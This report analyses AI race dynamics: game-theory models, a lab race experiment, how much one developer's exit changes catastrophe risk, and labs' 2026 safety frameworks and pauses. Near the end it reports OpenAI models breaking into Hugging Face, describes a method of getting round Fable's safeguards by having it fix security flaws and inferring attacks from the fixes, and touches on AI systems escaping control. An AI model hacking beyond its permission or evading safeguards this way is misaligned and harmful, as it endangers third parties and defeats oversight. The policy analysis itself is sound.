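leader's chance of winning = 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.5, the leader wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and over 99% of the time if m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because the same cut in safety raises the chance of winning more.

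Luck also changes how information about rivals affects risk. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, but those that are close abandon precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is larger unless luck has very little influence on who wins, so sharing this information usually lowers the risk compared with each state knowing only its own capabilities. They quote Albert Einstein's remark, printed in Newsweek in 1947, that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

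In another version of the model, the loser's technology can also cause a disaster. The more the loser's precautions matter relative to the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes. A state's precautions still reduce its chance of winning, but they now prevent less of the total danger, so it has less reason to take them. This version fits AI better than the original, since companies in second and third place also release powerful systems.

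*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can, in each period, deploy the most powerful version of a technology they can build, deploy a weaker version they understand better, or wait and learn more. With these options, safety research can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose a state can choose between a modest system with a 1% risk of disaster and a powerful one with a 10% risk, and it will accept a risk of up to 6% for the extra power. If research halves the powerful system's risk to 5%, the state switches to it, and the risk it takes rises from 1% to 5%. Research makes everyone safer only if it reduces the powerful system's risk below 1%. In the 2013 model, by contrast, making safety easier to achieve relative to capability never raises the risk.

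Stafford and colleagues also found that a close race can be safer. They compare the states to runners near the finish. Runners who are level can win honestly, and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind may be able to win only by cheating. A capable laggard that is bitterly hostile to the leader is therefore especially dangerous, and the risk falls if it catches up. If the hostility is only moderate, or the laggard is very weak, catching up raises the risk. Measures that hold a rival back, such as bans on selling it advanced chips, could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how far behind they leave the rival.

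### A race over many rounds

Developers usually make decisions about safety repeatedly. In 2020, the computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues modelled a development race with many rounds. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) summarised and extended the model. In each round, a developer either pays for precautions or skips them and moves s times as fast. Products bring in a little income each round, and the first developer to finish wins a large prize. A developer that never takes precautions loses everything with probability p. Over time, developers copy whichever behaviour earns more.

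If the prize is large and near, p has two thresholds. When p is below 1 − 1/s, developers all skip precautions and earn more by doing so. When p is above 1 − 1/(3s), they learn to take precautions without regulation. Between the thresholds, they would earn more if they all took precautions, but skipping them still spreads.

If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. At a risk of 50%, two careful developers earn 0.5 prizes each per unit of time, and two careless ones earn 0.375 each. But when a careless developer races a careful one, the careless one earns 0.75 and the careful one earns nothing. So each does better by being careless, whatever the other does.

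The 33% threshold is too high for society as a whole, because a disaster in this model ruins only the careless developers. Counting the losses of customers, bystanders and everyone else would lower it, perhaps to almost zero for a catastrophe that could kill everyone. If the prize is far away, income from products matters more than speed. Han and colleagues found that regulation can then do harm when the risk is low, by discouraging worthwhile innovation.

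Every developer in the original model competes with every other. Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated other arrangements with between 100 and about 1,000 developers. When each developer competed only with four or eight neighbours on a grid, almost nothing changed. When a few developers had many connections and most had few, carelessness became less common under nearly all settings. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence everyone by concentrating on a well-connected minority. This result may apply to the thousands of firms that build products with AI. The leading developers are few and all compete directly, so the original result probably describes them better.

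### Are two rivals worse than ten?

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that two can be the worst number of rivals. In the model, each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that harms all the players equally. The loosest restrictions any player chooses determine the risk. A player that is stricter than its most reckless rival therefore lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all players end up equally reckless, to a degree that depends on the player who most wants to win.

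With more competitors, a small advantage is less likely to decide the outcome. The gain from slightly loosening restrictions is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of competitors, a factor that falls from 0.25 with two competitors to 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten. Polborn concludes that adding competitors reduces recklessness, provided that the prize is small compared with the harm from a catastrophe. But if the competitor keenest to win values winning more than avoiding catastrophe, the same equations imply a stronger temptation to loosen restrictions with three competitors than with two. A new competitor who is keener to win than anyone else can also make all the others more reckless.

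A year later, Polborn co-wrote a paper that supports the opposite conclusion. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of doom rises. In the 2025 model, a firm gives up nothing directly by showing restraint, whereas here any money and staff used for safety are unavailable for speed. The assumption of a fixed total is partly realistic. Chips and experienced researchers are scarce, but a new AI company usually brings in new investors.

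The later paper also finds that once the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. For example, suppose AGI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster in which every firm loses 100, and that otherwise the winner gains 20. The winner's expected value is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −16, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival will build it anyway, a firm that stays out has an expected value of −30, so it would still rather win.

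More money for each firm always brings AGI closer in this model. If there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they spend part of it on safety, but above the critical number it adds to the danger. The model also predicts that if one firm can credibly commit to going more slowly, its rivals will slow down too. (Whether real companies respond like this is a separate question.)

### What people did in a laboratory race

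Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a short race game. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2.

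The winner could still lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of their moves that were Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 units each. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, a player who makes one Unsafe move against a rival who always chooses Safe wins outright with a 10% risk of losing everything, and can expect to earn about 99 units.

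The data supported neither of the two main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but participants chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. They also expected attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict choices in the race. They later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. The difference from the other groups was about a third of the typical variation between individuals, and only just statistically significant.

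Further analysis suggested that people were copying their rivals. After a rival's Unsafe move, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65–70%. This result narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance.

The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often, but the researchers looked for this only after their original predictions had failed. The effect is statistically significant in just one of the four main analyses that include it, where it applies to rounds after both players chose Safe. In the same analysis, the estimates are reversed for rounds after a player's own Unsafe move, with players who are ahead taking more risks. The claim is a reasonable hypothesis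 for another experiment to test.

A game like this can show that people sometimes match a stranger's recklessness even when they aren't natural gamblers and have no shareholders to satisfy. But it can't show that competition made them reckless, because nobody played without a rival for comparison. The participants also risked only their own winnings, while an AI company may be risking other people's lives. Unlike companies, the participants couldn't talk to each other, sign an agreement or be fined, and they had no reputation to protect. Companies also have far more at stake. Given these differences, they could be either more or less careful than the participants.

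### One mistaken launch is enough

Several developers can be more dangerous than one even if they aren't racing. Suppose five developers all want what is best for the world, and each could launch a system that would do more harm than good. Each studies the question independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that the launch is worthwhile. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one launches is 41%. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, a problem that the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse.

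A sixth developer with the same error rate would raise the total risk from 41% to 47%, because each developer adds another chance of error. In Polborn's model, by contrast, an extra player can lower the risk because all players face the same unknown limit and end up at the same distance from it.

Each developer could lower the risk by demanding stronger evidence than it would need if it were alone. To bring the group's risk back down to 10%, each of the five would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 2%. The developers could also decide together. If a launch required a majority, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is under 1%. Requiring unanimity, however, could block a beneficial system. If each developer had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, at least one would do so 41% of the time.

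The weakest assumption is that the errors are independent. Companies that use the same tests and read the same research will often be wrong together, and if they were always wrong together, the chance of a bad launch would be 10% regardless of the number of companies. But developers face the decision again with every new model. With three generations of dangerous models and independent errors each time, the chance of at least one bad launch would be 79%. Commercial pressure probably also makes each company more likely to err towards launching, so the curse and the race can reinforce each other.

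### When competition makes developers more careful

Customers can reward safety if they can recognise it. In Han's repeated race, a developer caught skipping precautions sells nothing in that round. Cimpeanu and colleagues use a market worth 4 per round, precautions that cost 1, and a speed advantage of 1.5 for skipping them. With those values, and leaving aside disasters and the final prize, even a developer that cares only about money earns more by being careful if its chance of getting caught is above 58% against a careful rival, or above 43% against a careless one.

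Customer pressure works much less well near the end of a race for a dominant position. In the same simulations, the final prize can be worth 10,000 after 100 rounds. A careless developer that beats a careful one then earns the equivalent of 150 per round from the prize and at most 2.4 from customers, so losing customers hardly matters. Customers also notice some dangers much more easily than others. A business will leave a supplier whose AI leaks its data or deletes its files, but it may never learn that the same system could help a stranger make a weapon.

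Rivals have the expertise to spot problems that customers miss, and a motive to look for them. In the model, a careful developer earns 0.6 in a round against a careless rival that goes undetected, but 3 if the rival is caught and loses all its sales. But the careful developer has an incentive to find faults whether or not they are important, and it can usually examine only what the other company has released. Rivals' scrutiny therefore does little against dangers that arise while a system is still in training.

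Liability could make a company consider harm to others before it launches. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) argues that an AI race will stop only if developers have to bear the cost of ruin themselves, and derives how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile again. For illustration, suppose that launching now has a 90% chance of earning a company 100 and a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves it with nothing, while a safe launch next year is worth 80. Without liability the company launches now, because 0.9 × 100 is more than 80. It waits if it would have to pay more than 100 after a disaster. But if a rival may launch first, a launch next year might be worth only 40, and the liability would have to exceed 500 to make the company wait.

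Competition raises the penalty needed to deter a company from taking risks, and the threat stops working once the penalty exceeds what the company could pay. Liability works best for serious accidents that leave the company solvent and the courts functioning. For larger risks, a government would have to charge companies in advance, for instance by requiring insurance before a launch. Insurers would then need a way to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

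## How much does one developer's choice change the total risk?

If one leading developer stopped building AI, the total risk of catastrophe could fall by several percentage points, rise by a few, or hardly change. The models of AI races describe how competition affects a whole industry, but a company deciding whether to stay needs to know how much its own choice changes the risk. That depends on how the risks from different developers combine and how much of the company's work its rivals would do instead.

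### Four parts of the marginal effect

A developer's choice can change four things:

- the date at which dangerous capability arrives
- who gets there first
- how much pressure the other developers are under
- the state of safety research, industry norms and the law

If the leading company leaves, it delays dangerous capability by the length of its lead over the runner-up. The date may not change at all if the third-place company leaves, unless the others were using its ideas.

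If the leading AI developer stops, the runner-up takes the lead. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Anthropic had promised in 2023 to halt work that might be dangerous, but early in 2026 it said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. How much it matters which company leads depends on how much more careful one is than another.

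A departure also leaves the remaining companies with one fewer rival, which in most race models lets them take more precautions. And it changes what the company can contribute to research and lawmaking. A developer with a leading model can study it and show regulators what it does, but one that has given up a fortune to stop may get more attention when it says AI is dangerous.

These parts often conflict. Scott Alexander opposes a campaign that focuses on persuading companies to stop unilaterally. thezvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises his worry that if no global pause follows, the world will have lost the developers who care most about alignment. thezvi disagrees and thinks people who quit the leading companies while raising the alarm clearly have an effect. Alexander gives more weight than thezvi to who finishes first, and less to public influence.

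### Three ways risks can combine

The calculations below use invented figures. They show how the effect of one developer's choice on the total risk depends on the structure of the problem, but they don't estimate the risk from any real company.

Suppose first that only the winner matters, because the first powerful system determines how the future goes. One developer has a 25% chance of winning. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if it wins and 20% if a rival does.

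- With the developer: 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20% = 17.5%
- Without it: 20%

Its departure therefore raises the total by 2.5 points if the rivals behave as before. Leaving lowers the total only if it makes the rivals safer by more than that:

fall needed in rivals' risk = chance of winning × (rivals' risk − own risk)

If the developer's own risk is really 18%, the rivals' risk needs to fall by only half a percentage point to justify leaving. The result also depends on which rival benefits. If the developer's whole 25% chance of winning passes to a reckless company with a 40% risk, the total risk without the developer rises to 25%.

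The answer is very different if a single developer's failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose four developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing one. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. If one developer leaves, the total risk falls by 4.3 percentage points, to 14.3%, even though that developer was as careful as the others.

That gain disappears if each remaining developer's risk rises from 5% to more than 6.6%. This could happen if the remaining developers had relied on the departed company's security tools, or if they took on its chips and customers and built more dangerous systems. If an unusually careful company with a risk of 1% leaves, the total risk falls by only 0.9 percentage points, and a rise in each rival's risk from 5% to 5.3% would cancel the benefit.

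Whether a company should stay or leave to reduce the total risk can depend on which of these two structures applies. Suppose the careful developer has a 10% risk, its three rivals have a 20% risk each, and all four are equally likely to win. If only the winner matters, the careful developer's leaving raises the total risk from 17.5% to 20%. If any failure is enough, and all four would eventually build dangerous systems, its leaving lowers the total from 53.9% to 48.8%.

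In the remaining case, the risk depends only on how much developers know about safety when dangerous capability arrives. They all read the same research, so by then either all of them have solved the problem or none has. It doesn't matter who finishes first, so one developer's departure reduces the risk only by delaying that arrival. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, a four-month delay lowers it by 0.7 percentage points and a seven-week delay by 0.3.

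Even those gains depend on safety research continuing at the same speed without the company. Suppose dangerous capability is two years away, so that the risk on arrival would be 16.2%. If the company's departure slows the yearly fall in risk from 10% to 9%, a four-month delay still lowers the risk slightly, to 16.0%. A seven-week delay is too short to make up for the lost research, and the risk rises to 16.4%.

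Each structure fits some dangers better than others. The winner's behaviour matters most if the first superintelligence could stop anyone from building another. For an engineered pandemic, a single failure by one developer with weak safeguards could be enough. Shared knowledge matters most if every company controls its systems in much the same way and that method has an undiscovered flaw. Someone who worries about all three dangers has to consider all three calculations.

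### How long leads last

The best data on the arrival date come from published test scores. Epoch AI tracks which released model has the highest score on its capabilities index. GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models in turn held it, for a median of about seven weeks each. Of those 17, OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

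Seven weeks is a reasonable first guess at the delay if a company cancelled one leading model and nobody else changed their plans. The estimate is less reliable for a company that leaves the field altogether, because Epoch AI counts models, and sometimes one OpenAI model took the lead from another. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead in September 2024, o1 replaced it 96 days later, and no other company led until late March 2025. Without OpenAI, the world would have waited between 96 and 194 days for a model better than o1-mini. In the example of a 20% risk that falls by a tenth a year, that delay would reduce the risk by between 0.5 and 1.1 percentage points.

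Many leads are also too small to show which model is better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 161.3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 when it came out 47 days later, but the confidence interval for each score is more than ten points wide. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, and notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. With margins this small, a company that will pause only when it has a significant lead may rarely have one.

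If all the companies with closed models stopped, models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, would remain available. From January to May 2026, the best open model was on average four months behind the best model of any kind, according to Epoch AI. That estimate counts an open model as caught up once the older leader is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

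The true lag is probably longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased. The lag also doesn't measure how fast open models would improve if the closed companies stopped. Open-model developers would then have no closed model ahead of them to copy, and finding new methods is usually slower than copying.

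Unreleased models also make the leads between companies uncertain. A company could be six months ahead internally while its public model is only a week ahead, and a rival could overtake it without announcing anything. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that a lead of the same length may also represent more progress than it used to. If AI research now moves twice as fast as it did, a seven-week lead contains about as much progress as 14 weeks used to.

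Short leads also make it less likely that only the first developer matters. If a second company can build an equally powerful system seven weeks later, and an open version follows within months, the first system can determine the future only if it does so almost immediately. That is possible if AI systems improve themselves very quickly. Otherwise, several developers will have dangerous systems at about the same time, and the calculation in which any one developer's failure is enough becomes more relevant.

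### Who has the computing power

A company's share of computing power gives some idea of how much the others would have to replace. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers were using for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same peak speed. The shares below are of the five developers' combined total.

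| Developer | Chips in use, December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

Google DeepMind may well have had more computing power than OpenAI, since their intervals overlap almost completely. Companies rarely disclose which chips they use, so Epoch AI worked mostly from electricity capacity, spending and media reports. Some of the inputs involve guesswork, and the first edition covers only American developers, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). The shares would be smaller if the table included the leading Chinese companies.

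These shares don't measure each developer's chance of winning. Anthropic had about two-thirds as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2025, yet six months later their best public models had almost the same score. Developers also use much of their computing power for things other than building new models. OpenAI used about half of its total in 2025 to serve customers.

The world also has many chips that none of these companies uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put OpenAI's share of the world's working AI chips at 10–15% at the end of 2025, and the five companies' combined share at probably less than half. Other firms use the rest to recommend videos, choose advertisements, run open models and so on. A developer with enough money could outbid some of them for chips.

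### How much would rivals replace?

Climate economists have studied a similar problem for decades. When one country taxes carbon, some of its steelmaking may move abroad. The country also buys less coal and oil, which lowers world prices and encourages other countries to burn more. Economists call the share of a country's emissions cut that other countries undo "carbon leakage". In *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* (2014), Branger and Quirion collected 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies. Most were between 5% and 25%, and the average was 14%. At that rate, a country that cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes lowers world emissions by 86.

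The equivalent for AI is the replacement rate, the share of a withdrawn developer's contribution that other developers make up. If a developer withdrew, its customers would move to rivals, as steelmaking moves abroad, and chips would become cheaper, as oil does. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026, and considers demand from OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. If either company stopped buying, other developers could probably get more computing power for the same money.

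The rate is probably much higher for AI than for carbon, at least for computing power. Steelmakers have to build new plants abroad, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and if either stopped renting, the owners would look for other customers. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Even a competitor may be willing to rent out its chips. In 2026 xAI, now SpaceXAI, agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. xAI wasn't giving up AI development, but the deal shows that a large amount of capacity can pass from one developer to another by contract.

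Suppose Anthropic withdrew and rivals took over some of its chips. The table below assumes that progress depends on the five companies' combined computing power, and that this power triples each year, as the world's stock of AI chips did in 2025. The last column again uses a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year.

| Replacement rate | Fall in the five companies' computing power | Time for growth to make it up | Risk saved by the delay |
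|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 10 weeks | 0.4 points |
| 14% (average for carbon) | 17% | 9 weeks | 0.3 points |
| 50% | 10% | 5 weeks | 0.2 points |
| 90% | 2% | 1 week | 0.04 points |

Even with no replacement, the delay is only about ten weeks, because the industry is growing fast. That is close to the seven-week median lead, although the two estimates use completely different data. The calculation is rough, because it leaves out the ideas that Anthropic's researchers would have had and treats chips that serve customers as if they all contributed to research.

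The replacement rate could also fall outside the range in the table. If two companies run many of the same experiments in secret, one company with both sets of chips might make faster progress than the two did separately, which would put the rate above 100%. The rate would be negative if the departure frightened investors or led other developers to slow down.

Policy can change it too. In the estimates Branger and Quirion collected, leakage averaged only 6% when countries charged imports for the carbon emitted in making them, and some estimates were negative. A government could similarly limit how many of a departing company's chips rivals can rent for training.

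Rivals also won't replace every kind of work equally. They have a strong commercial reason to replace a popular coding assistant, but less reason to replace research that makes everyone's systems safer. Suppose a company does 20% of the world's capability work and 40% of its safety research, and rivals would replace 90% of the capability work and 30% of the safety research. If the company closes, the world loses 2% of its capability work and 28% of its safety research.

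A company could avoid most of that loss by stopping only its capability work instead of closing down. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a pause in which the company would move its researchers to alignment and product improvement instead of dismissing them, and would resume training if its pause did not lead others to pause. The company might struggle to pay for this, since it would probably lose customers without new models.

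### What has been measured

Only the arrival date has anything close to a direct measurement. The index scores show how quickly released models overtake each other, and the computing estimates give a rough check. Both suggest that the absence of a single leading developer would delay arrival by weeks or a few months. But neither measures what rivals would have done in that case, and how much each month of delay lowers the risk is still a guess.

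Test scores and chips show which companies could build transformative AI first. Nobody has measured how much likelier one company's system is to cause a catastrophe than another's, yet a developer's effect on the total risk depends on this if only the first system matters. Companies are also poor judges of the difference. If five developers each believe that their own risk is 10% and everyone else's is 20%, all five will conclude that they make the world safer by staying in the race, and all five will be wrong if the true figure is 20% for each of them.

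The effect of competitive pressure is also a guess, because the race models depend on inputs, such as enmity, that nobody has measured for real companies. In the example where only the winner matters, a developer's departure would reduce the total risk only if its rivals' risk fell by more than one-eighth, from 20% to below 17.5%. No existing evidence shows whether the departure of Anthropic or OpenAI would lower their rivals' risk by that much, or at all.

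Influence on research, norms and law is the hardest part to estimate. Amodei's account of other companies copying Anthropic's practices is evidence that such influence exists, but it doesn't include an estimate of the risk avoided. A law that bound every developer could matter far more than a seven-week delay. But a company would need to show that it had made the law more likely, and that it could not have done so if it had stopped building, before counting the law in its favour.

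The guesses are therefore large enough to reverse the result. Suppose a company's departure would lower the total risk by 0.3 points through delay and raise it by 2.5 points by handing the company's chance of winning to less careful rivals. The total would rise by 2.2 points if nothing else changed. If the departure also cut the rivals' risk by 3 points, the total would fall by 0.8. A conditional pause like Irving's could provide some of the missing evidence, because the company would see how its rivals responded before giving up much of its lead.

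## How have developers responded to one another's restraint?

In 2026, several AI companies paused part of their work while their rivals kept releasing models. No rival has publicly said that it slowed down or sped up because of someone else's pause, and it's impossible to tell from the dates whether any did. There is better evidence that companies speed up when a rival launches something impressive. Companies have also written rules for dealing with careless rivals, and some of these rules allow them to accept more risk themselves.

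### Rules about less careful rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles models that could cause severe harm, allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the competitor has released such a system. It must also judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor.

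In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks every developer should do. For AI that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that all developers protect their models against theft, even by leading states. On its own, it promises only to fund ambitious security projects, log and analyse its critical development work, test its models' alignment, and publish reports that outsiders review.

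If AI systems across the industry pose a high risk, Anthropic may still go ahead by arguing that its own systems add relatively little to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". It must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report, which normally needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

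Anthropic also promises to respond to competitors' caution, in two situations that concern models able to automate AI research:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

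More likely, one competitor is close behind and outsiders don't know how careful it is. In that case neither promise requires a delay, although Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. If every developer adopted the second promise, universal caution would be stable because no developer could justify being less careful than the rest, but universal carelessness would also be stable because no developer would have careful competitors to match.

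These promises may already apply. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report from November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. One test for the research threshold is whether automation has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress, and METR's October estimate for Anthropic was close to that.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, last updated in April 2026, is vaguer about rivals. Before a general release, the company needs a safety case, an argument that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and a corporate body has to approve it. According to ConductAtlas' summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, the company acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework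 v3.1*, an independent analysis, criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgment with little outside accountability. Outsiders would therefore struggle to tell whether rivals' carelessness had begun to affect what Google DeepMind considers acceptable.

OpenAI may soon change its rule. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the framework, after its models had broken into Hugging Face and its unreleased model Astra had approached the framework's highest danger level for cyberattacks. By 9 November, OpenAI's *Safety* page listed a new system for tracking and stopping AI workloads but no new framework, so the 2025 text seems to have remained in force.

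### Why companies want such clauses

Anthropic argues that one careful developer cannot keep the total risk low. If Anthropic paused to add safeguards while others continued, it argues, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

OpenAI's stated reason is narrower. Once a competitor releases an unprotected system, people who want to cause harm can use it instead, so OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm. The news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) attributed the change to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly. Both explanations could be true.

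*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes another of Anthropic's reasons. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level could oblige the company to add very expensive safeguards or even pause, so it had an incentive not to declare it. Softer consequences might lead to more honest reports. This is a serious argument, because a strict rule is of little use if the company bound by it also decides when it applies.

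The old promise was also weaker than many people believed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who had pushed for the change pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing even if other developers did not.

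### How small additions become a large risk

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer judge its system by the risk it adds to what rivals have already released. Suppose the riskiest system available has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each developer may release one that is up to one percentage point riskier. If each uses the full allowance, the first release raises the maximum to 3%, the next developer measures from 3%, and the fifth release brings it to 7%, even though no developer added more than one point. At the recent rate of one new leading model about every seven weeks, this would take eight months.

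OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its competitor would not necessarily stop this ratchet. Suppose a competitor's system would cause 10 units of harm without safeguards, and its safeguards prevent half, leaving 5. If OpenAI then released a more powerful system that would cause 14 units without safeguards, and prevented 60% of that harm, 5.6 units would remain despite its better safeguards. The requirement not to increase the overall risk "meaningfully" helps only if somebody adds up the small increases.

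The clauses make more sense for misuse than for loss of control. If the same criminals could attempt an attack with either of two models, withdrawing one might not reduce the danger, even though there would be no danger without the two models. But each system that could escape human control adds its own risk, whatever rivals have already released.

Anthropic's definition also depends on the word "unavoidably". If a rival released its system early because of Anthropic's previous launch, part of the rival's risk was avoidable. Developers could prevent the ratchet by measuring every release from the same fixed starting point. In the first example, that would keep the riskiest system at 3%, however many companies released one.

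### Pauses and releases in 2026

The table compares the year's main episodes of restraint with other developers' releases around the same time. The release dates come from thezvi's *AI #173*, 9to5Mac, Bloomberg, AFP, Reuters, 9to5Google, OpenAI and Techkoll.

| When | Who held back, and how | Other developers' releases |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-June | The US government suspends Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GLM-5.2, an open model from China (same week) |
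| August | OpenAI pauses some work on Astra, two weeks of one kind of training, and its largest planned run of that kind | Grok 4.6 (12 August); DeepSeek's experimental V4 Flash (21 August) |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic halts outside cyber evaluations and pauses its riskier training environments for several weeks | GPT-6 Astra (3 September) |
| Announced by 25 September | OpenAI pauses the training of its most capable models | Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September) |
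| Reported 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Gemini 4 Argon (announced 30 September); Tencent's Hy4 flash (19 November) |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic delays its next large training run from November to at least January | GPT-6 Cyber (5 November) |

According to thezvi, the White House, not Anthropic, suspended both models in June, using export controls after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Someone could ask Fable to fix a program's security flaws and then work out from the repairs how to attack the original program. Two models that remained available, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could easily find the same flaws, so the suspension removed little of that particular danger. Deciding whether to suspend Fable therefore required a comparison with rivals' models.

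No rival took the lead, at least among the models people could use. Fable had been well ahead on one widely used index. Without it, the top model was Opus 4.8, slightly ahead of GPT-5.5. But the episode is weak evidence of how rivals respond to voluntary restraint, because they had reason to fear that the government would treat them the same way.

OpenAI's pauses in August were its own decision and depended on its own safeguards, not on what rivals did. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that they affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also stopped many projects involving Astra or cyberattacks until they met a stricter security standard. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice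 president at OpenAI, told reporters work would stay paused for "as long as it takes". OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began to release GPT-6 Astra six days later.

Permanent safeguards may slow a company more than a short pause would. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing power. If that applied to all of OpenAI's work, and its computing power tripled each year, it would need about nine weeks of growth to make up the difference.

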